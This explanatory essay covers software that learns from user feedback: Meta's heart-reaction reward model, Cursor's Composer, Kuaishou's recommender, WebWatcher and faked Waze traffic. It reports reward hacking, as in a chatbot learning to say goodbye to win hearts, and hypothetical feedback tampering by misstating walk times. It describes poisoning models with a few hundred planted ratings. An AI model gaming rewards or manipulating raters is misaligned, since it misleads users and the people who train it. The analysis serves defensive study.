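# Systems that learn from user behaviour, and how their reward signals get gamed

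## How a system learns from what its users do

Some software improves by recording what people do with it. A search engine counts which results people click. A map service can compare the routes it proposed with the routes people drove. Chatbot makers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, and the makers of coding assistants check whether a programmer kept the suggested code or deleted it. In each case a program turns the record into a number, and a training procedure changes the system to increase that number. The data come from people using the system for their own purposes, which a laboratory test can only imitate. However, the number never exactly measures what the user wanted.

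Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose what to show, say or do. It is a large trained model in a modern assistant, but can be a two-row table in a simple program. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. An *episode* is one complete attempt by a user, starting with the request, and the *outcome* is what the user wanted to achieve, whether or not it was recorded.

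### The learning cycle

A hypothetical phone app guides visitors on foot from a railway station to a museum. It can offer two routes, A and B.

A visitor asks the app for a route to the museum, and the policy picks one and shows it. The visitor may walk the route to the end, turn off halfway or close the app. The app logs the route, the starting time and, if it is still running when the phone reaches the museum, the arrival time. An episode with no logged arrival is a *silent episode*. The visitor may have reached the museum with a flat battery, or given up and taken a taxi. An episode that ends without the outcome is a *non-arrival*, whether or not the log shows it.

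Next, code turns each line of the log into a reward. Whoever writes this code makes choices that are easy to overlook. The code might give one point per recorded arrival, or more points for a quicker one. It also has to handle the silent episodes, even if only by skipping them.

The update then shifts the policy towards whatever earned more reward. With two routes, the system can average the reward for each and recommend the better one more often. With a language model, training adjusts a very large set of numerical weights so that well-rewarded kinds of response become more likely. The next visitors use the updated guide, and their walks are logged for the next update.

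After its first 2,000 trips the guide's log holds this:

| | Trips | Recorded arrivals | Average time of recorded arrivals | Silent trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1,000 | 600 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Route B | 1,000 | 950 | 14 minutes | 50 |

The averages include only trips with a recorded arrival. The log has no duration for the other trips and no reason for the missing arrivals. How a reward rule treats these trips can reverse the ranking of the two routes.

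Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs the same cycle on a live product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company serves a version of its coding model, Composer, to customers and collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their interactions. Cursor turns these into reward signals, which it uses to update all the model's weights. It then runs a set of fixed tests to check whether the new version has become worse in some unexpected way before replacing the old one. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

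Developers hurry to collect new data because a log records how people responded to the policy running at the time, and it is out of date once that policy changes. Data from the current policy are called *on-policy*. Even with such data, Jackson and colleagues find the signal noisy and need large batches to see progress. Training on older data would also risk pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. For Tab, a model that proposes edits for the programmer to accept or ignore, Cursor said that releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

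The policy also determines which data the system collects, so an error in one cycle removes some of the evidence that could correct it in the next. If the guide stops recommending route B, new trips on B no longer appear in the log, and the system can't find out whether B has improved or whether the guide was wrong about it from the start.

### Proxies, implicit feedback and explicit feedback

The guide's log records where a visitor's phone is, but not whether the visitor got into the museum. A phone near the museum is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the outcome, and it is usually a good one.

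Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective, which nobody observes, as r\*(x, y) and the proxy reward as r̃(x, y), where x is the request and y the system's response. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

An arrival scores 1 and a failure scores 0. A visitor who gets in with a flat battery has a true score of 1 but a recorded score of 0, a gap of +1. A visitor whose phone comes close to the museum wall, but who never finds the door, has a true score of 0 but a recorded score of 1, a gap of −1. Such errors don't always make the guide's advice worse. If batteries go flat equally often on both routes, the ranking of the routes stays the same, but a tunnel that cuts off the signal on one route makes that route look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues therefore call a proxy misspecified when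 it does not preserve the order of preference that the true objective would give.

Proxies are built from two kinds of feedback. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a system records during normal use and that its makers interpret as a judgement, such as a click, a copied answer or, for the guide, a completed route. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating at the museum door.

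Middleton's *Interface agents*, a review of early assistants that learned about their users, compares watching users with asking them for feedback. Watching is the least intrusive way to learn but generally the hardest, because the data have no labels. Developers can get positive examples only by assuming that what the user did is what the user wanted. Asking provides labels, which usually lead to better results, but users will not put much effort into supplying them.

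The systems that Middleton reviewed had problems with both explicit ratings and implicit signals. GroupLens, which recommended newsgroup articles, asked its users to rate every article they read, but lazy users did not. Letizia, a browsing assistant, took a short viewing time as a sign that a page was irrelevant, but a reader who found a phone number in three seconds would have produced the same short viewing time. Cursor's published measures for Composer also rely on implicit signals: whether the model's edit stays in the code, and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied.

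### Reward hacking and feedback tampering

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the intended outcome. Suppose the museum has a locked side gate nearer the station, and the app logs an arrival whenever a phone comes within fifty metres of the building. A guide that sends everyone to the side gate gets more recorded arrivals, and gets them sooner, but its visitors can't enter there. This can happen without anyone designing the guide to cheat, because the update favours the option with the higher average reward.

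Definitions differ in how much damage they require. Wang and colleagues cite a formal one under which optimising the proxy must strictly lower the expected true reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, requires only that a policy improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. This wider definition covers harm from factors the reward simply leaves out. If the reward counts only minutes, for example, a guide may come to choose a steep, unlit staircase because the reward omits lighting. The wider definition is also better suited to systems that learn from users, since a team that cannot observe the outcome can seldom show that it got worse.

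Wang and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as training optimises the proxy more strongly. Early on, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual responses that were rare in the data behind the proxy, and for these a high reward no longer reliably indicates quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs start aiming at it. *EvalSafetyGap* offers a suggestive comparison from outside user feedback, though it covers only one model family on one benchmark and so cannot establish a general rate. On that benchmark, which tests reward hacking in tool use, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%.

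*Feedback tampering* is reward hacking that works by changing the source of the feedback. If the guide's reward is the star rating and its policy also writes the on-screen text, it can announce "this walk usually takes 25 minutes" before a 14-minute walk. It will probably get better ratings than an honest guide would for the same walk. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model, which is trained to predict feedback and whose predictions serve as the reward.

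*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for influence on how the reward function is trained or updated. It puts interference with the function's inputs in a separate category, which would include a guide writing false arrivals into its own log. In the broader usage, the log counts as a source of feedback, so writing false arrivals into it is tampering of the same kind.

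They also give a test for whether a system has an incentive to tamper. The system must be able to cause the event in question, and the event must raise the reward it observes. In the guide's case, the chain runs from the text on the screen to the visitor's expectations, then to the rating, and then to the reward. If a person sets the text and the policy picks only the route, that particular chain is broken. A missing chain rules out the incentive, but a complete one shows only that tampering could raise the reward, since the actual influence may be zero.

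*REALab* (2020) holds that any feedback mechanism will be open to influence, so users may come to approve actions they would not have endorsed at first. This worry seems overstated in practice for a guide that only picks between two routes. It is much more plausible for a chatbot, which addresses all its text to the person who will judge it and can learn to manipulate that person.

### WebWatcher

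A small system from the early web shows how a sensible team ends up training on a proxy. *WebWatcher* (Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues, 1995) describes a program from Carnegie Mellon University that helped people find things by following links. The user filled in a form stating the goal, such as a technical paper by a certain author. WebWatcher then sent back a copy of the page the user had come from, with its recommended links highlighted and every link rewritten to pass through WebWatcher so that it could log each click as implicit feedback. Users could ignore the advice at any step. They ended the session by pressing "I found it" or "I give up", and the program recorded this explicit feedback at the end of the log as success or failure.

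The team was clear about what it would ideally predict, a function it named LinkUtility:

LinkUtility: Page × Goal × User × Link → [0, 1]

Its value is the probability that following this link from this page leads along a shortest path to a page that satisfies this user's current goal. That is close to the outcome, and examples of it are very hard to come by. One session shows one path, and whether it was the shortest depends on all the links the user left alone. With sixteen links on a page, the average in the team's data, there are nearly 17 million ways to take six steps. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trained on a simpler function, UserChoice:

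UserChoice: Page × Goal × Link → [0, 1]

This is the probability that an arbitrary user will select the link. They chose it because it was one "for which training data is more readily available", and they still expected it to be useful. Every click produced an example for each link on the page, positive for the link the user chose and negative for the rest, so nobody had to label anything by hand.

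The learning methods received each link as a list of about 530 yes-or-no features, which marked the presence of particular words in the link, in the sentence around it, in the headings above it and in the user's stated goal. One method, Wordstat, makes it easy to see how clicks turned into advice. For each word it counted the links that contained it and the share of those links that users had followed. It then combined the shares p₁, p₂ and so on for the words present in a new link:

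score = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

In a hypothetical example where users followed a quarter of the links containing "papers" and a tenth of those containing "publications", a link with both words would score 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325.

The test used 30 sessions in which three people, starting from the same page, looked for technical papers. They succeeded in 23, and the average search went six steps deep. The team trained each method on 29 sessions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. Winnow, which learns a weight for each word, ranked the link the user chose first in 30% of cases and among its top three in 54%. A random pick would have matched the user's choice 6% of the time. When Winnow gave advice only in the 10% of cases where its confidence was highest, it ranked the user's choice first 53% of the time.

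This was a respectable start from very little data, though Armstrong and colleagues warned that they did not know whether it would carry over to other users, goals or sites. The 30% measures agreement with users, not whether anyone who followed the advice would have found a paper sooner.

The seven failed searches show the difference. Every session supplied training examples, and an example was positive if the user had followed the link, so the links people followed before giving up also counted as positive. This isn't stated outright, but it follows from how the examples were built. If the failed searches were of average length, they contributed about 42 of some 180 positive examples. Some of those clicks may have been reasonable steps, but the label did not distinguish them from the wrong turns. In Wordstat, each one raised the score of every word in the link. The test had the same fault,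 since a method that correctly predicted a wrong turn in a failed search scored a hit.

Each log file ended with the user's own verdict on whether the search had succeeded, so a stricter label could have counted only clicks from successful searches. That label would have been closer to LinkUtility but not equivalent to it, because a successful search can include detours.

Freitag, Joachims and Mitchell (1995), in the short progress paper *WebWatcher*, counted over 1,300 user traces, more than 700 of them collected since the program's official release at the start of August. WebWatcher based its suggestions mainly on these traces. A visitor who clicked a link because WebWatcher had highlighted it left the same record as one who would have clicked it anyway, so the suggestions could in principle produce the evidence that supported them.

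In *Web Watcher*, Joachims, Freitag and Mitchell (1997) reported more than 5,000 tours of the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. According to Middleton, the later program also learned differently, using reinforcement learning to find the best path to pages related to the user's keywords.

In reinforcement learning, an action's value is the sum of the rewards expected to follow it, so a link can score well because of pages beyond the one it opens. Suppose one link leads to a dull index page that matches none of the keywords (reward 0), and the index leads to a page that matches them all (reward 1). The first link is worth 1. A second link, to a page with a partial match (reward 0.3) and nothing useful beyond it, is worth 0.3. A program that predicts clicks could easily rank the second link higher if its wording is more tempting.

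That changed the target from the next click to the path, which is what LinkUtility was about. The reward was still a proxy, but it was now the match between the words on a page and the words the user had typed. A page can contain every keyword and still be the wrong page. Middleton's review gives accuracies of 43% for a word-matching method and 48% for humans but does not describe the test, so these figures cannot be compared with the 30% from 1995. The review also does not mention "I found it" or "I give up" playing any part in the reward.

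## Choosing which user behaviour to reward

WebWatcher's makers trained it on clicks because clicks were plentiful. Meta's AI group faced a similar choice when it decided to train its chatbot on ordinary users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) admit that picking a signal often begins with "vibes". They then require the signal to have enough data, a correlation with long-term satisfaction, and a clear positive or negative meaning. These requirements are sensible, but they leave out slow signals, unrecorded failures and people who send false signals on purpose.

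### Five tests for a signal

A reward signal's closeness to the outcome matters most. The route guide's team could measure it by standing at the museum door for a day and comparing the people who come in with the arrivals in the log. They would mainly need to check whether the signal ranks the routes in the same order as the outcome would.

The more often users give a signal, the smaller the improvement the team can detect with it. If a version of the product collects 1,000 positive signals, chance alone typically moves that count by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), or 3%. The guide needs about 1,300 trips to log 1,000 arrivals, while a chatbot whose users react to one message in a thousand needs a million messages to collect as many reactions.

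A delayed reward limits how often the system can learn and makes it harder to tell what caused the result. A visitor who is still using the app after two weeks may have taken six walks with it, and the log doesn't show which walk led them to keep using it.

The reward signal should also record failure. A thumbs-down or a deleted edit shows that something went wrong. Other signals record only success, so failure and indifference look the same in the log.

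The last test is whether the policy or strangers can produce the signal without the outcome it is meant to measure. Reward hacking is possible if the policy can do this, and strangers who can may fake the signal for money or for fun.

Six common signals do unevenly on these tests:

| Signal | Closeness to the outcome | Frequency | Delay | Trace of a failure | Who can produce it without the outcome |
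|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Loose: it reflects a link's wording more than the page behind it | Almost every visit | Seconds | None: wrong links get clicks too | The policy, with tempting wording; automated scripts |
| Route taken | Moderate: people also follow bad advice | Most trips with location switched on | Minutes | A detour, without its reason | The policy, by offering no alternative; simulated phones |
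| Arrival event | Close, apart from cases like the locked gate | 1,550 of the guide's 2,000 trips | 10 to 14 minutes on average | Silence, which may also hide a success | The policy, by choosing the wrong gate; simulated phones |
| Heart reaction | Loose: it mostly follows tone | About 0.1% of messages | Usually short | None: nearly all messages get no heart | The policy, with warm farewells; people planting ratings |
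| Kept edit | Fairly close, though kept code can be faulty | Most edits | Up to an hour or so | A deletion, but nothing if the system made no edit | The policy, by making only safe edits; users who don't check |
| Return visit | Moderate: habit and lack of choice also bring people back | At most a few times per user per week | Days or weeks | Absence, which has many causes | The policy, by leaving tasks unfinished; automated accounts |

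The arrival event is the best candidate for the guide, if the team can work out how to handle the silent trips. For a coding assistant, the best candidate is the user keeping a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

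The most frequent signals are often ambiguous. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal in this work is whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a response. Every response yields a data point, but a user who continues may be enjoying the chat or repeating a question the model misunderstood.

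### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues chose this signal mainly because of its link with retention, even though it is rare and has no counterpart for failure. Retention here means that a user was active again between 8 and 14 days after their first active day.

They compared each new user's first-day reactions with retention, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts and image requests that day. If a user's share of responses with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 1.08 times as high. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 20% of users normally return, a 1.08-fold increase in the odds corresponds to about 21.3% returning. The link between hearts and retention was modest but statistically significant, and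 it was the strongest positive link among the signals they compared.

Only one message in a thousand received a heart, too few to guide training directly, so the team trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a response would receive one. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and replaced the part that writes text with one that outputs a score. The training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The team raised the share of hearts in this set to 10% to give the model enough of them to learn from.

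On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen response without one 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data for safety barely improved how it scored refusals.

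Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Hearts come from separate conversations, so a heart may be due to the response, the topic or the user's mood. To test how much the pairing matters, Han and colleagues discarded one response from each pair in a public set of paired judgements. Accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 3%. This suggests that unpaired data can work, but the labels in the test still came from people who judged every pair, whereas only a few users choose to leave hearts.

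The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, a reward model scored them, and the team used the best one to update the chatbot. A penalty kept the new versions from drifting too far from the original. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both judged by reward models that learned from expert annotators. They differed only in the weight on P[Love], which was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

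| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate in the live test, against the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose from 0.1% to roughly 0.11% with the moderate version and 0.128% with the aggressive one. The moderate version's relative gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can account for many of them. The aggressive version's gain is much too large to be chance.

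Helpfulness fell by about 4% of the baseline score at a weight of 0.1 and about 16% at a weight of 0.3. Han and colleagues regard some trade-off of this kind as unavoidable, since training effort spent on one objective isn't available for another. The lower weight avoided most of the loss in helpfulness, but safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

The chatbot also became more cheerful, and it began to say goodbye. Users tend to leave a heart when they end a chat warmly, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In one high-scoring reply, the chatbot responded to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

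Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the boundary seems less clear from their own figures. The moderate version already said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The farewells were the most obvious symptom, but they probably produced few of the extra hearts. Per million responses, the aggressive version had about 280 more hearts than the baseline and about 20,800 more messages with "bye". If those messages earned hearts at twice the usual rate of 0.1%, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the cheerier tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer reply may be what people want there, or it may just be easier to like, and we can't tell which from the heart rate.

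To address this, the team tried several weights, choosing lower ones when the farewells became obvious. They suggest that future work reward a high P[Love] score only if the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye could then still earn reward at the end of a chat, where it is appropriate, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Hearts, retention and the 0.95 correlation

The link between hearts and retention doesn't show that more hearts cause more benefit. A cheerful person may leave more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the chatbot writes. Someone who uses the chatbot for company may do both, while someone who gets one correct answer about train times may do neither. The named controls cover how much people use the app and one kind of use, but not temperament or most of the reasons people open it.

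Even if satisfaction does cause users both to give hearts and to come back, training could still break the link between the two, because a policy can get hearts without satisfying users, for example by saying goodbye prematurely. Hearts would then rise while retention stayed flat or fell.

The association is also small compared with the changes that training produced. The odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to a difference of ten percentage points in the heart rate, but the aggressive version raised that rate by only 0.028 points. Even if the whole association were causal and scaled evenly, the odds of retention would rise by only about 0.02%.

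The live test had the random assignment needed to check for an effect on retention, but Han and colleagues report only how often users gave hearts. They list retention and trust as signals to explore later. A rise in retention would be better evidence that users benefit than a rise in hearts, though people also return to products that do them little good.

The study also found a much stronger correlation, of 0.95, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. Han and colleagues had P[Love] score each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared the average scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare the results. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would make P[Love] a useful predictor.

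However, P[Love] only forecasts hearts, and the 0.95 validates that forecast without showing whether hearts are a good proxy for satisfaction. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted which phones would come within fifty metres of the museum would still count a phone at the locked side gate as a success. Han and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction, but recommend using P[Love] to block bad releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

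### Direct feedback or a reward model

Meta put a trained model between its users and the reward. Some teams see that model as the weak point and argue that a system is harder to game if it learns from user behaviour directly. The argument is easier to judge if one splits the proxy gap in two. Let r\* be the true objective, f the feedback that real users would give on average, and r̂ the reward model's prediction of it, all on the same scale:

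r\* − r̂ = (r\* − f) + (f − r̂)

The first bracket is the error in the feedback itself, as when a user leaves a heart for a warm but useless reply. The second is the error in predicting the feedback. Using behaviour directly removes the second error but not the first.

Prediction errors can do damage. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they trained their main reward model on annotators' preferences. Twelve versions in, their training overshot. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the new version's responses above the old one's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth (how much people used the product, among those who used it at all) fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated any figure above 65% as a warning, and later versions improved engagement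 again.

That team tried hearts too, along with thumbs, written comments and continued chats. It ended up using only predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation, and only to select training examples. In its view, how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

Recommender systems have had a similar problem. An experiment in *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source recommender, included scores from a separate, frozen recommendation model in the reward. Those scores kept rising while the recommendations became less accurate. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to ranking models that score unfamiliar outputs unreliably, which lets a policy raise its score without improving its recommendations.

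The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose main and Lite apps have 400 million daily users. It claims that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. The reward is based mainly on how long a person played a video. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the system compares it with the same person's playing times for videos of similar length. If someone played a 30-second clip for at least as long as they played eight of their last ten clips of similar length, the clip scores 0.8. Videos with scores in the top quarter of each batch get a reward of +1, those with an explicit "dislike" get −1, and all others get 0.

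The team tested this reward against a reward model that combined several objectives. Both systems had the same new architecture, and the figures are changes from the previous system, OneRec-V1:

| | Reward model, main app | Direct feedback, main app | Reward model, Lite app | Direct feedback, Lite app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.503% | +0.172% |
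| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.798% | +4.008% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +11.284% | +3.958% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +15.919% | +7.704% |

Direct feedback did slightly better on time in the app, which the team treats as the most important measure. The reward model did better on likes, comments and forwards in both apps, and on watch time in the Lite app. According to the team, each system improved what its reward measured. The direct reward comes mainly from playing time, while the reward model also covers interactions.

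This is a fair comparison of two recommenders, but it doesn't test which is easier to game. Testing that would require a measure of what viewers got out of the videos, but every measure here is a form of engagement. A policy that kept people watching videos they later regretted would score well in most rows of the table.

When Kuaishou's system learned only from reactions to videos chosen by the older pipeline, watch time in the main app rose by 1.05% but comments fell by 4.98%. When it also learned from reactions to its own recommendations, comments rose by 6.39%. In a separate test, where the new system handled all requests, views of videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite app. The team calls this drop a critical challenge, and a reward based on playing time would do nothing to discourage it.

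In a search system, *OneSearch-V2* (2026) also replaces a separate reward model with direct behaviour feedback. The stated reason is that reward models overfit to a narrow slice of old logs, which is again an argument for removing the prediction error.

Jackson and colleagues make a different argument for Cursor, that real users expose cheating that a simulated coding task would reward with a higher score. Real programmers are trying to get something done, so they will complain or delete the code, which makes each attempt at gaming something like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also consider the risk of gaming greater with real users, because the model can exploit every step between the user's action and the reward. Cursor's model, Composer, did learn two ways of avoiding penalties. In the A/B test of one update, 2.28% more edits stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied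 follow-up.

Their central claim is that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to establish whether a given reward does capture what users want. Users expose cheating when they notice the failure, the system records their reaction, and the reward counts that reaction against the policy. The first two conditions are often met when a programmer's tests fail. A visitor at the museum's locked gate notices the failure at once, but the system has already logged an arrival. Someone who has spent an hour on short videos had no task to fail at, so there may be no failure to notice.

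Training directly on users' hearts would probably have prevented some of Meta's farewells. P[Love] had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and it appears to have extended this to greetings and gibberish, where real users would have had little reason to leave a heart. A policy trained on actual hearts would have learned that goodbyes rarely earned them there. It would still have learned to be cheerful, because cheerfulness did win hearts. It would also have needed an enormous amount of traffic to learn anything, since users left only one heart per thousand messages. Playing time is frequent enough to use directly, but a rare signal like the heart practically requires a reward model.

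### Fake traffic

So far the false signals have come from the policy, but people outside the company can produce them too, and they might not need many. In the guide's data, route A has 600 recorded arrivals averaging 10 minutes. If somebody added 300 fake walks of 22 minutes each, the average would rise to 14 minutes, the same as route B.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones slowly through Berlin, and Google Maps displayed traffic jams on streets that look empty in his video, CNN reported. Weckert said the false jams sent drivers another way. But Maps registered normal traffic whenever a vehicle passed the cart at normal speed, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). In a light-hearted statement printed by 9to5Google, Google said that its traffic data came from a variety of sources and that Maps could tell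 cars from motorcycles in several countries, but not yet wagons.

Weckert had to find 99 phones, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, used software that posed as phones running Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. They ran their tests on empty roads in the middle of the night and stopped whenever a real user came near. One simulated slow car was enough to create a jam on a road with no other Waze users. A thousand simulated cars, all running on one server, kept a jam on the map for an hour. When some cars on a road were fast and others slow, Waze gave extra weight to the majority, which helps against a single fake car but favours anyone who can simulate many.

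The obvious defences turned out to be weak. Checking that a device connects through a mobile network fails if the attacker pays for a data plan. An attacker can get around limits on each account by opening more accounts, and around account checks by using disposable phone numbers. Discarding reports that contradict each other would give the attacker a new way to suppress honest drivers' reports, by contradicting them.

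Wang and colleagues propose a defence based on physical proximity, which software can't easily fake. The server occasionally asks one phone to broadcast a random code over WiFi and a second phone to repeat it. In road tests at about 65 miles an hour, this worked 98% of the time for cars less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Each success links two devices in a network. Real drivers build links with many others, while simulated phones can link only to each other and to the few real phones their owner carries. An algorithm that starts from trusted points, such as public WiFi networks at known addresses, and follows links at random will rarely end up among the simulated phones.

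Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. When the fakes depended on a single real phone, the algorithm ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user at least 98% of the time. The attacker needed about 500 real phones on the road to reduce the algorithm to guesswork. The network was synthetic, and they don't claim that the same figures would hold for Waze.

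Weckert's cart of phones would have passed a proximity check, because the phones were real and were on the street. Proximity checks make a crowd harder to fake, but they can't show that a phone is in a car. A map service needs other evidence for that, such as the ordinary car that drove past the cart.

### Planted ratings

A chatbot that learns from ratings has the same weakness, and rating an answer takes little effort. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of hidden manipulation of AI models, lists thumbs-up ratings among the ways to influence training without access to a company's systems. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that for existing methods of combining feedback, one rater who misreports their preferences can make the resulting policy arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The proof uses a constructed example in which the rater exaggerates a preference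 about something nobody else cares about.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tried the attack on two small open models with 7 billion parameters. The attacker could only write prompts and vote responses up or down. The prompts led the model to sometimes produce a chosen statement, which the attacker then upvoted. With 200 planted ratings in a training set of 2,000, the main model accepted that an invented animal existed on as much as 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

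The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings don't counteract them because they are about other things. If that is right, a company can't rely on a large user base to offset planted ratings. The explanation also suggests that obscure topics are more vulnerable than popular ones, where honest users would be rating the same answers.

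The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. It used an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its solutions, but the invented animal and the false headlines appeared in free text only when there were very many planted ratings. Even with 5,000 planted ratings in a set of 10,000, only 16% of answers repeated the planted content. The effect was also much smaller with a second training method. Commercial systems may have safeguards that open models lack.

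Earlier work suggests that such attacks are harder. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker had to corrupt at least 5% of the feedback data to succeed, which would be 50,000 ratings in a set of a million. Both findings may be right, because the attacks had different aims. Making a model choose a false statement about an obscure subject plausibly takes far fewer corrupted ratings than overturning its general behaviour. The first kind of attack is the more realistic threat for a public chatbot, since one person could submit a few hundred ratings.

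The defences resemble those for maps. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording the authority of the source behind each rating and how fast its ratings arrive, and watching for sudden shifts within one group, such as a 400% increase in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. This would catch a crude campaign, but a hundred ratings spread over many accounts and several weeks might not move any average enough to trigger an alert. It therefore also makes sense to cap how much one account, or a cluster of linked accounts, can contribute on a single subject.

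Filtering for harmful content is less useful here. Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in the data for P[Love] and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That can work against ratings that favour dangerous replies, but a safety model would not flag a false claim about an animal or a share price. If the company logs where each rating came from, it can at least remove the planted ones and retrain once somebody has spotted the falsehood.

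## Keeping failed attempts in the record

Deleting planted ratings improves a training set. Teams also delete records that are incomplete, such as a walk with no arrival time, an answer that stops mid-sentence, or a command that the computer couldn't run. Skipping these records is easier than scoring them, but they are more likely than complete ones to be failures, so skipping them changes what the system learns to do.

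### Average cost with and without the failures

Suppose the guide's team counts every trip without a recorded arrival as a non-arrival, although some of those visitors may have reached the museum with a dead phone. The team wants to recommend the quicker route. The 600 recorded arrivals on route A took 10 minutes on average and the 950 on route B took 14, so the team would choose A if it compared only recorded arrivals.

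A visitor at the station doesn't know yet whether they will be among the arrivals. What matters to them is the average over all attempts. Let p be the share of trips that arrive, t the average time of those trips in minutes, and c the cost of a non-arrival, also in minutes:

average cost = p × t + (1 − p) × c

If a non-arrival costs 40 minutes, for the wasted walk and the wait for a taxi, route A averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 minutes. Route B averages 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 40 = 15.3. The ranking depends on c:

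| Cost of a non-arrival | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-arrivals dropped | 10 | 14 | A |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 13.8 | A |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 14.3 | A |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 14.8 | B |
| 40 minutes | 22 | 15.3 | B |

The routes tie if we count a non-arrival as about 21 minutes, only seven more than a successful walk on B. Most people who set out for a museum and never got there would probably say they had lost more than that.

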